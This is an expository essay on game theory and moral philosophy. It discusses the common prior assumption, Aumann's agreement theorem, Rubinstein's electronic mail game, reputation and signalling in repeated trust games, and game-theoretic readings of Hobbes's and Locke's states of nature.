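*Agreeing to Disagree* (Aumann, 1976) summarises Harsanyi's argument that two people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities, so people's probabilities should differ only if their information differs. Game theorists call this the Harsanyi doctrine.

Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists accepted personal utilities but not personal probabilities. Most economists rely on Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, which derives both from the individual's own preferences. Under the common prior assumption, people's beliefs differ only because their information differs, though nobody expects differences in musical taste to be explained that way.

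A common defense of assuming that players share a prior is that economists could explain anything if they were free to choose each person's prior. In *Bayesianism and the Common Prior Assumption in Game Theory*, Hédoin (2016) finds this unconvincing because economists are already free to choose each person's utilities, which is no less arbitrary. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* also disputes the claim that anything can happen once priors differ.

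Hédoin thinks the doctrine is most plausible for lotteries and for natural events that happen repeatedly, where people can often agree on objective chances. It is harder to defend for social events. Suppose Ann has excellent rules for choosing a prior and wants to predict what Bob will do. The right prediction depends on Bob's beliefs, and therefore on whether he follows the same rules, which she can't learn from the rules alone. Herbert Gintis answers that common priors are a product of common culture. This seems plausible for two soldiers from one regiment, but it makes the common prior a fact about their upbringing rather than a requirement of reason. It also gives little reason to assume that the traveller and the stranger in the railway station share a prior.

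Gul (1998), in *A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View*, raised a deeper problem by asking what a prior represents. If it describes beliefs that players really held at some earlier time, the assumption that they shared a prior is understandable, but there is no guarantee that their beliefs were identical or that they knew each other's. If the prior is just a device for writing down the players' present hierarchies of belief, the earlier stage never happened, and it is unclear what it would mean to assume that everyone's beliefs at that stage were the same.

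According to Hédoin, Aumann replied that the earlier stage can be hypothetical, since formal arguments often depend on situations that never existed. Aumann proved that players have a common prior if those with the same information always have the same probabilities and everyone updates by Bayes' rule. Hédoin objects that the first condition is already the Harsanyi doctrine, so anyone who doubts the doctrine will also doubt the condition. Aumann's reply shows that assuming a common prior doesn't require a real earlier stage, but it gives sceptics no new reason to accept that assumption.

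### Agreeing to disagree

Aumann proved in a 1976 paper that if two people have the same prior, and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge, then those probabilities are equal, even if the two people have quite different evidence.

The proof considers the set of all possibilities that the two people's common knowledge leaves open. Throughout this set, the first person gives the event probability *q*₁, whatever she has privately learned. Averaging over everything she might have learned therefore gives *q*₁ as the event's probability within the set. The same argument for the second person gives *q*₂. Since they share a prior, the two averages are equal, so *q*₁ = *q*₂. This conclusion does not hold for the soldiers in the table. Soldier 1 always gives an 80% chance that the two have the same character, Soldier 2 always gives 50%, and both know it.

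Two people can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In an example adapted from Aumann, someone draws a card at random from four numbered 1 to 4. Ann learns only whether the number is above 2, and Bob learns only whether it is 4. The card is a 1, and they consider the chance that it is a 1 or a 4. Ann puts this at one-half and Bob at one-third, and each can work out the other's answer. But Bob thinks the card may be a 3, in which case Ann would not know whether his answer was one-third or 1.

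If they now announce their answers in turn, they will end up agreeing. Bob says "one-third", which rules out a 4, but Ann already knew that, so she still answers "one-half". She would have answered "zero" if the card were a 3, so Bob can rule that out. That leaves 1 and 2, and he changes his answer to "one-half".

Bonanno and Nehring (1996), in *How to Make Sense of the Common Prior Assumption Under Incomplete Information*, use this idea to answer Gul, starting from one of his examples. One person knows whether it is raining and the other does not. The second person puts the chance of rain at either 40% or 50%, and the first thinks these two estimates are equally likely whether or not it is raining. No common prior fits both people's beliefs, because the first person's beliefs make the estimate unrelated to the weather, while the second's make rain more likely when the estimate is higher.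 Yet Aumann's theorem does not reveal the problem, because there is no event about which they knowingly disagree in the way the theorem rules out.

There is, however, a ticket they would value differently. It pays the following number of cents.

| | Second person's estimate is 40% | Second person's estimate is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| **Rain** | 0 | 22 |
| **No rain** | 20 | 2 |

The first person expects 11 cents in either weather, and the second expects 12 with either estimate. Both expectations are common knowledge. Bonanno and Nehring prove that, for two people, having a common prior in a weak sense is equivalent to having no disagreement of this general kind. The condition concerns only what they believe now, so it doesn't need an earlier stage. (For more than two people the mathematics requires a further condition, and Bonanno and Nehring are unsure whether it has a meaning of its own.)

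This makes the assumption of common priors clear but also makes it look less realistic, because sincere people often seem to disagree openly and at length. Morris considered such disagreement perhaps the most compelling argument against common priors. Aumann accepted that his theorem might count as evidence against Harsanyi's view, but he did not think the evidence was conclusive, because people who respect each other may still suspect each other of systematic bias.

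Lederman, in *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree*, defends common priors in another way. Aumann's proof assumes that several further things are common knowledge:

- which prior the two people share
- that both update on their evidence by Bayes' rule
- that anyone who knows something knows that they know it
- that both update only on truths

The usual argument for the Harsanyi doctrine supports at most the claim that rational people have the same prior, not that they know they do. Lederman constructs six examples in which all four conditions hold but are not all common knowledge, and the two people still agree to disagree. For instance, two jurors might share a prior while each suspects that the other began the trial with a harsher view of defendants. Each can then attribute the other's opinion to that harsher view instead of to evidence. Hanson (2006) notes that standard models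 rule this out because nobody in them can be unsure of anyone's prior.

So people who openly disagree may still have common priors, but anyone who defends that view has to give up some of the common knowledge usually assumed along with common priors.

The theorem is also harder to apply to moral disagreement because it is about probabilities. If two people agree on all the facts but one cares more about loyalty, they differ in their utilities, and the theorem gives no reason to expect them to converge. It applies only if they treat a moral claim as true or false and assign it a probability. Suppose one is 90% sure that a promise to a dying friend still binds after the friend's death, and the other is only 30% sure. If they share a prior and know that they do, each should treat the other's confidence as a sign of considerations they may have missed. If their priors differ, the other's confidence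 may reflect only a different starting point, and they could go through every argument together and still disagree.

Whether players start from the same beliefs also matters for trust between groups. *Public Disagreement*, which models people who differ in both priors and information, warns that lasting differences in belief can impede interaction across social and ethnic boundaries. Two groups with the same prior could overcome unjustified distrust by sharing what they know, but groups with different priors may also need guarantees.

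### Does a Bayesian player need equilibrium?

Kadane and Larkey held that a Bayesian needs only a probability for what the other player will do, and no theory of equilibrium. In Harsanyi's reply, conscientious soldiers could expect either act from each other, but Hédoin also quotes him as defending a stronger view, a form of Bayesianism that "uniquely specifies the subjective probabilities" a rational person can use in a given situation. He proposed simplicity as one criterion for choosing these probabilities.

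Without something like this stronger view, Kadane and Larkey seem to be right. In a game of chicken, two drivers may each be certain that the other will swerve, so both drive on and crash. Each made the best choice given his beliefs, but their choices were not in equilibrium. Even common knowledge that both are rational would not prevent this, because swerving is also rational for a driver who expects the other to drive on.

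A common prior does prevent it. If the prior gave any probability to the crash, a driver who drove on could not be certain that the other would swerve. More generally, Aumann proved in 1987 that rational players will play a *correlated equilibrium* if they share a prior that covers everything relevant, including their own choices. In this kind of equilibrium, each player may receive a signal suggesting an act, and does best by following it if the others follow theirs. A traffic light is an everyday example. Gintis argues that social norms work in the same way, by prescribing what each person should do. Aumann's theorem therefore supports Harsanyi against Kadane and Larkey, but only for people who accept a common prior, and Gul attacked this use of the theorem in his comment.

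### When something is almost common knowledge

Lipman shows that a common prior implies little about beliefs at any finite number of levels. Suppose an asset is worth either 1 or 2. The owner thinks it has a two-thirds chance of being worth 1, a buyer thinks it has a one-third chance, and both priors are common knowledge. The owner values it at 4/3 and the buyer at 5/3, so both would trade at 3/2. People with a common prior could never have common knowledge that both expect to gain from such a trade.

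Lipman then builds a model *with* a common prior in which the two people have the same beliefs as before, up to any level we choose. He makes many equally likely copies of each possibility. Each group of copies that the owner can't tell apart has two of the low value and one of the high value, so the owner gives the low value the required probability of two-thirds. Each of the buyer's groups has one low copy and two high ones. The owner's groups use up the low copies first, which leaves some high copies in which the owner knows that the asset is worth 2. But with enough copies, reaching those cases takes a very long chain of what the owner thinks the buyer thinks the owner thinks.

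The same construction works for any model with finitely many possibilities, provided that nobody rules out something that somebody else considers possible. No finite series of questions about what people believe about each other's beliefs could then reveal that they lack a common prior. In theory, even distant levels of such beliefs can determine what people do, although the dispute may have no practical importance if nobody thinks through more than a few levels.

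The best-known demonstration is Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game (1989), adapted here to the earlier stag hunt payoffs (3 each for a joint hunt, 0 for hunting the stag alone). There is a stag in the forest on half of all days, and only Hunter 1 can see whether it is there. On other days, hunting the stag brings 0. If there is a stag, Hunter 1's computer sends a message to Hunter 2's, which automatically confirms it. The first computer confirms the confirmation, and so on until a message is lost. Each message has a 1% chance of being lost. Each hunter sees only how many messages his own computer has sent.

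1. If Hunter 1 sees no stag, he goes for hares.
2. If Hunter 2 has received nothing, there is a 99% chance that there is no stag, so he goes for hares.
3. Suppose Hunter 1 has seen a stag and sent one message but received no reply. Either his message went astray (1%) or the reply did (1% of the remaining 99%). The chance that his message never arrived is 1/1.99, or just over 50%. In that case Hunter 2 goes for hares. Hunting the stag is worthwhile only if Hunter 2 is at least 50% likely to join in, so Hunter 1 goes for hares.
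4. Suppose Hunter 2 has received one message but no answer to his confirmation. By the same calculation, it is slightly more likely than not that the confirmation never arrived and that Hunter 1 is in the position just described. Hunter 2 goes for hares.

The argument continues without end. The hunters never hunt the stag, even after fifty messages have gone each way.

The hunters would do better if Hunter 1's computer sent one message and Hunter 2's never replied. Hunter 1 would then be 99% sure that the message had arrived, and there would be an equilibrium in which he hunts the stag whenever he sees one and Hunter 2 joins him whenever the message arrives. Confirmations do harm because a missing reply becomes a reason for doubt, and this doubt spreads to cases where many replies have arrived.

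Rubinstein himself found it hard to believe that a person with the number 17 on the screen would hold back. Real hunters would probably stop counting and go. In the dissertation *Uncommon Knowledge*, Lederman argues at length that common knowledge is not important in explaining social behaviour. The mail game may therefore be better evidence about ideal reasoners than about us. Two people who make a promise face to face avoid the difficulty because, as Aumann points out, an event becomes common knowledge between two people when both are present and see each other there.

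Hans Carlsson and Eric van Damme (1993) reached a similar result without any messages. In their "global games", each player sees the payoffs with a small private error. Suppose a hare is worth *x* whatever the other hunter does, while the stag is still worth 3 to each if both hunt it and 0 to a lone hunter. If both hunters know *x* exactly and it lies between 0 and 3, it is an equilibrium for both to hunt the stag, and also for both to catch hares. Now suppose each hunter has only an estimate of *x*, with an error of at most 0.01. Before getting their estimates, they consider all values over a wide range equally likely, including some above 3 and some below 0 (a hare may carry disease).

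A hunter whose estimate is exactly 3 thinks there is an even chance that the other's is higher, and anyone with a higher estimate goes for hares. Hunting the stag is therefore worth at most 1.5 to him, so he goes for hares too. A hunter with a slightly lower estimate then has the same reason to doubt his partner, and the argument repeats for lower and lower estimates until it reaches 1.5, where a hunter with an even chance of a partner is indifferent between the stag and hares. A similar argument, working up from zero, shows that everyone with an estimate below 1.5 hunts the stag.

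If a hare is worth 2, both hunters go for hares, although each is certain that they would do better together. Carlsson and van Damme showed that in two-player games of this sort, small errors lead players to the "risk-dominant" equilibrium. When the players' positions are symmetrical, as here, each player in that equilibrium makes the choice that would be best if the other were equally likely to make either choice.

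For two people who want to cooperate, the risk of being let down therefore matters as much as the reward. If a hunter whose partner deserts him receives 1 in compensation, hunting the stag with an even chance of a partner is worth (3 + 1)/2, so the cutoff rises from 1.5 to 2. Raising the reward for success from 3 to 4 would raise the cutoff by the same amount, but neither hunter receives compensation if both turn up.

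## How hidden motives can sustain cooperation over time

When Claudia and Laura exchanged promises, Claudia knew whether Laura had a conscience. Suppose Claudia now knows only that Laura is conscientious with probability *p* and selfish otherwise. As before, Claudia is selfish and moves first, they interact once, and a conscientious Laura has a guilt cost of 1.5.

If Claudia performs, a conscientious Laura performs too and a selfish one defects, so Claudia's expected payoff is 2*p*. If Claudia defects, both types of Laura defect and Claudia gets 1. She should therefore perform if *p* is at least one-half. When two soldiers with hidden consciences chose simultaneously, the conscientious stayed only if at least two-thirds of the population was conscientious, and the selfish always fled. Claudia needs less confidence that Laura is conscientious because Laura will not perform if Claudia defects.

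### Beliefs that follow from conduct

Subgame perfection does not help much here. A subgame has to start at a node the player can recognise, and Claudia cannot tell whether she is in the branch with the conscientious Laura or the one with the selfish Laura. Rasmusen (2005), in *Dynamic Games with Incomplete Information*, sets out the usual replacement, called perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It consists of a strategy for every type and a set of beliefs, which must meet two conditions:

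1. At every point, each player's strategy for the rest of the game is the best one given her beliefs and the other players' strategies.
2. Wherever Bayes' rule applies, beliefs follow by that rule from the prior probabilities, the equilibrium strategies and the acts the players have seen.

Suppose a quarter of Lauras are conscientious and always perform. If selfish Lauras always betray, then a Laura who performs must be conscientious. But if selfish Lauras perform one time in three, then 25% of all Lauras are conscientious and perform, and another 25% are selfish and perform. Seeing Laura perform therefore raises Claudia's belief that she is conscientious only from 25% to 50%.

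Bayes' rule does not determine beliefs after an act that no type would choose in equilibrium, because applying it would require dividing by zero. The definition does not restrict beliefs in that case.

### Building a reputation and spending it

The two women now deal with each other a fixed number of times, and both know that number. If Laura betrays Claudia, she gets 3 in that round but reveals her motives, and Claudia never performs again. When *p* is 10%, there is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium in which they behave as follows until one of them defects.

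| Rounds left, including this one | Claudia's belief that Laura is conscientious | Chance that Claudia performs | Chance that a selfish Laura then performs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 10% | 100% | 78% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 50% | 43% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 33% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |

We can work backward from the last round, where Claudia needs a belief of at least one-half. In the round before, a selfish Laura performs just often enough to raise Claudia's belief to that level. If the belief starts at 25%, Laura performs half the time overall, which is just enough to make Claudia willing to perform in that round too. By the same reasoning, each extra round halves the belief Claudia needs, to 12.5% with three rounds left and 6.25% with four. With ten rounds, a chance of one in a thousand is enough.

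Near the end, Claudia's own wavering keeps a selfish Laura indifferent between betraying her and performing. Betrayal brings Laura 1 more now, while performing gives her an even chance of collecting 3 instead of 1 in the next round, an expected gain of 1.

In a relationship of a hundred rounds, neither woman defects in the first 96, even though there is a 90% chance that both are selfish.

### Tit-for-tat and the known last round

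*Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* (Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues, 1982) proved a result of this kind for the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose at the same time. If both know which round is last, and it is common knowledge that both are selfish, they defect in every round. Yet people in laboratory experiments often cooperate for a while and earn more by doing so. The paper explains this with a small doubt about one of the players.

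Mutual cooperation pays 1 each, mutual defection pays 0, a lone defector gets *a* (more than 1) and a lone cooperator gets *b* (less than 0), with *a* + *b* below 2. The players add up their payoffs without discounting. Everyone knows that one player, Column, is selfish. The other, Row, is probably selfish too, but Column thinks there is a small chance *d* that he can only play tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying whatever Column did last. The proof runs roughly as follows:

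1. Once it is common knowledge that Row is selfish, both players defect in every remaining round, so each gets 0 from then on.
2. If Column defected in the previous round, a selfish Row defects now. A tit-for-tat player would never cooperate at this point, so cooperating would give Row away.
3. Suppose *n* rounds remain, Column cooperated in the previous round, and she thinks there is a chance *q* that Row plays tit-for-tat. She can cooperate until he defects and then defect for good. This earns her *n* against a tit-for-tat player and at worst *b* against a selfish one, so she can expect at least *qn* + *b*. If she defected in the previous round, she has to sit through Row's retaliation first, but can still expect at least *q*(*n* − 1) + 2*b*.
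4. A selfish Row can play tit-for-tat himself. Since he answers each of Column's defections with one of his own, his total can fall short of hers by at most *a* − *b*. He can therefore expect at least *q*(*n* − 1) + 3*b* − *a*.
5. Suppose Column has just cooperated. If a selfish Row defects now, he gets at most *a* and nothing afterwards. If he cooperates, he gets at least *b* now and at least *q*(*n* − 2) + 3*b* − *a* later. Cooperating is better whenever *n* is greater than (2*a* − 4*b* + 2*q*)/*q*.

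While that many rounds remain, a selfish Row behaves exactly like a tit-for-tat player. Column learns nothing from watching him, so *q* stays at *d*. If *a* is 1.5, *b* is −1 and *d* is 0.1, the threshold is

(3 + 4 + 0.2)/0.1 = 72 rounds.

The standard payoffs, with 1 subtracted from each to fit this scale, give a threshold of 82. It does not depend on the game's length, so Row starts to waver no earlier in a game of a million rounds than in a game of a hundred.

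Column might still defect early on. But she loses some of the gains from cooperating with Row with each spell of defection, so in equilibrium she cannot do it often. Counting her early defections and Row's replies to them, at most about 236 rounds in the example include any defection. If we also exclude equilibria that both players could improve on, neither player defects until 73 rounds remain.

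Kreps and colleagues call these bounds loose. If Column were certain that Row played tit-for-tat, the formula would allow defection in the last ten rounds, but she would defect only in the last one. Claudia and Laura, with the same 10% chance of an unusual player, kept cooperating until four rounds from the end.

Cooperation can be sustained even when Column knows that Row is selfish, as long as Row is not sure that she knows. He plays tit-for-tat in the hope of deceiving her, and she acts as if deceived because she benefits too. The result still holds with further layers of uncertainty, such as when Row knows that Column knows but Column is unsure whether he does. A distant gap in common knowledge therefore allows two selfish people to cooperate, whereas a similar gap in the electronic mail game stopped two hunters who both wanted to cooperate. *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*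 reports that a very slight lack of common knowledge about the number of rounds also makes cooperation possible.

### Doubt on both sides

It is strange to base a theory on a player who can only play tit-for-tat, because his choice in each round depends on what happened in the one before, not just on which outcomes of the round he prefers. Kreps and colleagues therefore considered a second model with a more familiar motive, in which each player thinks there is a small chance that the other enjoys mutual cooperation. A player who enjoys it has an *a* of less than 1 and is conscientious in the same way as Laura.

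The second model has an equilibrium in which both players cooperate until the last few rounds. If either defects, the other takes it as a sure sign of selfishness and cooperation ends. This equilibrium requires each player to be unsure whether the other is selfish. If everyone knows that Column is selfish, she will defect in the last round whatever she expects Row to do. A Row who enjoys *mutual* cooperation can't get it in that round, so he defects too, and by the usual backward reasoning both defect in every earlier round. Claudia and Laura needed doubt about only one of them because Laura moved second, so her conscience could affect how she responded to what Claudia had already done.

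Cooperation is also not assured in the second model. Even if two players were certain that they both enjoyed mutual cooperation, they would be in a stag hunt, which still has an equilibrium where both defect throughout. The mathematics does not guarantee that players will settle on the cooperative equilibrium, though one could argue that they will because it is better for both.

Weinstein and Yildiz (2012) proved in *Reputation without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games* that tit-for-tat can come from ordinary motives. A player who is unsure of the payoffs in each round, including his own, may hold beliefs that make tit-for-tat his only reasonable plan. However, the construction relies on players not knowing what they themselves want, and on a real chance that someone's payoffs differ substantially from the dilemma's. If it is common knowledge that all the payoffs are very close to the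 dilemma's, both players defect in every round of a finite game, however long it lasts.

People can also hide how patient they are. Maor and Solan (2018), in *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors*, studied a repeated dilemma with no fixed end, in which neither player knows how much the other cares about the future. Each either always defects or cooperates until the other defects. With the standard payoffs, a player with discount factor δ is willing to cooperate if the chance that the other will cooperate is at least (1 − δ)/δ. This threshold is 67% if δ is 0.6 and only 11% if δ is 0.9. A patient player can take more risks with a stranger, because she loses a little in one round if she is wrong and gains for a long time if she is right. But she must also expect the stranger to be confident enough that she will cooperate, and so on up the hierarchy of beliefs.

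### What a suitable odd type can support

The tit-for-tat type makes cooperation possible, but other unusual types lead to other results. Fudenberg and Maskin proved in 1986 that, in a long enough two-player game, a small chance of a suitable unusual type can support almost any average payoffs that give both players more than their reservation values.

In the unequal arrangement described earlier, Claudia performs in every round and Laura in only two out of three. Suppose each woman thinks there is a 10% chance that the other is devoted to these terms, meaning that she will keep to them until either woman departs from them and then defect for good. If Laura is devoted, Claudia gains an average of one-third per round by keeping to the terms instead of facing permanent defection. Even with only a 10% chance that Laura is devoted, this gain is enough to keep a selfish Claudia performing as long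 as at least 91 rounds remain. In a game of ten thousand rounds, the two would keep to the unequal terms for almost the whole game.

So doubt about motives replaces the infinite future and produces the same excess of equilibria. Fudenberg and Maskin themselves replied that we can judge an equilibrium by the kind of irrationality it requires. Rasmusen thinks it reasonable to suppose that a few people play tit-for-tat, whereas someone who insists on being cheated every third round seems much less likely.

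This reply is partly convincing, but it does not always favour fair arrangements. In a society with a settled hierarchy, many people may be attached to unequal terms and ready to turn against anyone who departs from them, and these people could easily outnumber those who play tit-for-tat.

A more mathematical reply applies when one long-lived player meets a series of people who each play once but know the whole history. Take a baker who decides each morning whether to use good flour, while that day's customers decide whether to come. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, consider the one act that such a player would most like to commit to. If there is any chance that she is the sort of person who always chooses it, then in *every* equilibrium a sufficiently patient player gets nearly as much as if she had made that commitment.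 The baker can use good flour every morning. Customers who stay away must have expected bad bread, so each such morning makes later customers think it more likely that she always uses good flour. This can happen only a limited number of times before they start coming.

This reply does not work for the prisoner's dilemma. Weinstein and Yildiz point out that a player in that game would most like to commit to defecting, and a reputation for always defecting does not support cooperation. The result also depends on opponents who play only once. When both players are long-lived and equally patient, Cripps and Thomas (2000) found that something like the folk theorem still holds with a small amount of doubt.

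It also doesn't guarantee trust when one party moves first. If nobody trusts Laura, she never gets the chance to show how she would have acted, so distrust can last forever even if she is conscientious. The baker doesn't have this problem, because people can learn what flour she used even on a morning when nobody came.

### When a costly act reveals good character

Before the first exchange, Laura might try to prove that she is conscientious, perhaps with an expensive gift. This fails if there is only one exchange. If Claudia trusts her, a conscientious Laura gets 2 instead of 1 and a selfish Laura gets 3 instead of 1. The selfish Laura has more to gain from Claudia's trust, so she would copy any gift that a conscientious Laura would find worth giving.

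An act that requires some sacrifice can separate good types from bad only if bad types must sacrifice more or gain less by doing it. A three-year guarantee demands more of a dealer who sells bad cars, because he will have to pay for the repairs. Honest people can also gain more from such an act when they expect a longer relationship. In *Temporal Embeddedness and Signals of Trustworthiness*, Przepiorka and Diekmann formally model this second idea, which they take from the legal scholar Eric Posner.

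In their model, some trustees are likely to deal with the truster again and others are not. The relationship ends if the truster refuses to trust or the trustee betrays her. Using the standard payoffs, suppose a long-term trustee has a 75% chance of another exchange after each one. If the truster trusts him, he can expect 2/(1 − 0.75), or 8, by staying honest. A short-term trustee gets 3 by betraying her once. Either gets 1 if she refuses. A gift of cost *c* therefore separates them if

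8 − 1 > *c* > 3 − 1.

If the gift costs 3, for example, only long-term trustees find it worth sending, so the truster can safely trust anyone who sends it. If it cost less than 2, short-term trustees would send it too, and the truster couldn't use it to tell the two types apart.

Trustees may not send a gift even when it could separate the two types. If long-term trustees are rare and the truster would infer nothing from a gift, no trustee has a reason to send one. Bayes' rule doesn't rule out her belief, because in this equilibrium she never sees a gift. For such cases, Rasmusen describes the "intuitive criterion" proposed by In-Koo Cho and David Kreps. Under this criterion, the truster should conclude that a gift costing 3 comes from a long-term trustee, because a short-term trustee would lose by sending it however she reacted. Long-term trustees then have a reason to send it.

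Signals can also be wasteful. If more than one trustee in eight is long-term, the truster does better by trusting everybody than by trusting nobody, even without gifts. Przepiorka and Diekmann show that gifts then lower the total payoff of trusters and trustees, partly because this total includes what betrayers gain. If half of trustees are long-term, a truster expects a payoff of 4 without gifts and 4.5 with them, so she still has good reason to want gifts.

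The gift reveals patience rather than conscience. Posner suggested that people follow many social norms to show that they are interested in lasting relationships. A Foole who plans to stay in town could follow these norms as carefully as an honest neighbour.

### Good conduct and its imitation

Dasgupta writes in *Trust as a Commodity* that honest and dishonest people both invest in their reputations, and that both may behave honestly, though from different motives. Claudia gets the same help for 96 of the hundred rounds, whichever motive Laura has. Rasmusen remarks that hypocrisy can be "just as good for deterring misbehavior" as virtue.

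If we care only about what people do, imitated conscientiousness is almost as valuable as real conscientiousness while many rounds remain. It is much less valuable near the end, or when Laura could cheat without Claudia finding out. The imitation also means that a conscientious Laura cannot show what she is like during those 96 rounds, because a selfish Laura would have done exactly the same.

The imitation would also fail if it were common knowledge that no Laura had a conscience, because Claudia would then defect from the first round. A few conscientious people, or a widespread belief that they exist, can therefore support a great deal of cooperation among people without a conscience.

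A player can gain by imitating a type that is also tempted to cheat. Pei (2020), in *Trust and Betrayals*, studied a seller who meets an endless series of buyers and is always tempted to cut quality, whatever her type. The types differ only in how much good work costs them. Suppose that shoddy work for a trusting buyer pays the seller 1, that good work costs her either 0.2 or 0.6, and that buyers need at least an even chance of good work to trust her. If buyers knew that her cost was 0.6, a patient seller could average at most 0.4. If they think it might be 0.2, however unlikely that is, she can average up to about 0.62 by repeatedly building a reputation, exploiting it and rebuilding it. A seller whose cost really is 0.2 gains nothing from the buyers' uncertainty.

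Whether a selfish Laura's good conduct counts as moral depends partly on what she has promised. If she promised to perform in all hundred rounds while intending to betray Claudia in the last one given the chance, her earlier help is real but also part of a deception. Row deceives nobody if Column knows that Row is selfish and plays along. Their cooperation is closer to good manners between people who do not much like each other, and neither seems to have grounds for complaint before the last few rounds.

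## Hidden motives in moral theory

A small doubt about Laura's conscience kept two selfish women cooperating for 96 rounds, but in Hobbes's argument for government, peaceful people attack one another because they are unsure of each other's motives.

### Hobbes and the fear of one's neighbours

Hobbes held that people without a government would be in a war of every man against every man. John Rawls and David Gauthier read this "state of nature" as a prisoner's dilemma, in which people attack because they do better by attacking, whatever their neighbours do. But Hobbes also wrote of people who "would be glad to be at ease within modest bounds". These people would rather live beside a peaceful neighbour than conquer him, so they are not in a prisoner's dilemma.

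Michael Moehler therefore proposed the stag hunt as a better model. It makes fear the cause of war, as Hobbes did, but it doesn't show that war is unavoidable, because universal peace is also an equilibrium.

Later models add uncertainty about players' types. Slomp and La Manna (2009), in *Hobbes, Harsanyi and the Edge of the Abyss*, used a version of chicken with incomplete information. Hun Chung, in *Hobbes's State of Nature* (2015), argues that any model without uncertainty is wrong, because Hobbes blamed war mainly on uncertainty, not egoism. Chung's game has modest people, who prefer peace to conquest, and dominators, who prefer the reverse. Nobody can see which type a neighbour is. The numbers below are chosen to illustrate such a game.

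| | Modest person's payoff | Dominator's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the peace | 2 | 2 |
| Attacks a peaceful neighbour | 1.5 | 3 |
| Both attack | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps the peace and the neighbour attacks | −*L* | −*L* |

*L* is larger for people who value their lives more. If *L* is 0, the modest have the same payoffs as a soldier with a guilt cost of 1.5.

Dominators always attack. Suppose they make up a share *q* of the population and all modest people keep the peace. A modest person then expects 2(1 − *q*) − *Lq* from keeping the peace and 1.5(1 − *q*) + *q* from attacking. Keeping the peace is at least as good as attacking if *q* is at most 1/(3 + 2*L*). This limit is one third when *L* is 0, about 4% when *L* is 10, and about 0.5% when *L* is 100. Above the limit, universal war is the only equilibrium, even though nearly everyone may prefer peace.

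Chung's result has the same form. War is the only equilibrium if there are enough dominators, or if people value their lives highly enough.

A strong wish to survive leads to war only if striking first is much safer than waiting. In the table, only a person who is caught unprepared risks the loss *L*. Suppose instead that attacking a peaceful neighbour carries a 1% risk of death, and that being unprepared for an attack adds 20 percentage points to the risk of dying. People who value their lives more will then fear both risks more. However highly they value life, they can tolerate a share of dominators of nearly 5%, because attacking becomes the safer choice only when the odds of meeting a dominator exceed 1 to 20.

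Vanderschraaf (2006), in *War or peace?*, had already objected to deriving war by pure reasoning. When people differ in their motives, such a derivation has to assume they have a great deal of common knowledge, which seems unrealistic in anarchy. In his model, people have no common knowledge, but they meet repeatedly and change their behaviour as they learn from experience. Some populations settle into peace and others into war, depending on how they start, but a small percentage of dominators is often enough to cause war. The most cautious moderates start attacking after a few bad encounters, which gives the others worse experiences.

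### How trust unravels

Schaefer and Sohn (2021), in *Unravelling into war*, criticise both models. They object that Chung's model allows only two types and needs either a substantial number of dominators or people who value their own lives almost without limit. People who valued their lives that highly would refuse any generous act that carried the slightest risk, which is hard to reconcile with Chung's claim that war does not require egoism. Hobbes himself thought that the pains of life could lead people to count death among the goods. Vanderschraaf's model needs fewer dominators but relies on computer simulation, whereas Hobbes wanted to deduce war like a theorem in geometry.

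Schaefer and Sohn treat the standard payoffs as material and add a concern about inequality. A player who ends with *m* while the other has *m*′ gets

*m* − α|*m* − *m*′|,

where α differs from person to person and is private. (Dominators have a negative α and enjoy being ahead, but the argument does not need them.) A lone attacker gets 3 − 3α, a peaceful person under attack gets −3α, and the payoffs for joint peace and joint war remain 2 and 1. It follows that a person prefers peace if the chance that the neighbour is peaceful is greater than (1 + 3α)/6α.

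| α | Chance of a peaceful neighbour needed to keep the peace |
|---|---|
| 1/3 | 100% |
| 1/2 | 83% |
| 1 | 67% |
| Extremely large | Just over 50% |

Suppose everyone knows that α is spread evenly from 0.2 to 1.

1. People with an α below 1/3 attack even a neighbour who is certain to be peaceful. They make up a sixth of the population, so at most 83% keep the peace.
2. If 83% keep the peace, people with an α below 1/2 attack too, which leaves 62.5%.
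3. Even a person with an α of 1 needs a 67% chance of a peaceful neighbour, so nobody keeps the peace.

If people could see each other's motives, 69% of pairs could live in peace, but none can when motives are hidden. Distrust spread in the same way among soldiers when the payoff they lost to guilt ranged from 0 to 3.

Schaefer and Sohn prove that the conclusion holds however few people have an α below 1/3, provided that the rest are spread evenly up to 1. The result fails for any higher limit. If α ranges from 0.2 to 2, for example, about 7% of people would still attack anyone, but there is an equilibrium in which 83% of the population keeps the peace. Schaefer and Sohn acknowledge that partial cooperation can survive, and describe their condition as roughly that the population is "not too altruistic".

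Vanderschraaf's worry about common knowledge also applies here. People without a government, courts or a census have to know how α is distributed, know that everyone else knows it, and follow the reasoning to its end. This takes three steps if a sixth of the population is certain to attack, but twelve if only 1% is, and each step relies on everyone else having taken the one before. In the 1% case, people who stopped after two or three steps would mostly keep the peace, at least until they learned otherwise from experience.

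The claim to have dispensed with dominators also depends partly on how "dominator" is defined. The people who start the unravelling don't enjoy being ahead, but they attack peaceful neighbours for gain, which makes them dominators in Chung's and Vanderschraaf's sense. Schaefer and Sohn reply that their model at least separates greed from a love of domination.

Even if we accept the model, it supports a weaker government than the absolute sovereign Hobbes wanted. When α ranges from 0.2 to 1, a fine of 0.4 for attacking a peaceful neighbour is enough to make universal peace an equilibrium. Universal war remains an equilibrium, so people would also need a reason to expect others to keep the peace.

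### Locke and doubts about enforcement

John Locke thought better of people than Hobbes did. In Locke's state of nature, everyone may enforce a moral law, but war still breaks out occasionally. Commentators usually give three reasons: there is no common judge, people disagree about what the moral law requires, and they favour themselves. In *Locke's state of nature and its epistemic deficit*, Chung (2022) argues that these three together do not guarantee even occasional war in every plausible version of Locke's state of nature, and that for such a guarantee people must also lack some kind of knowledge.

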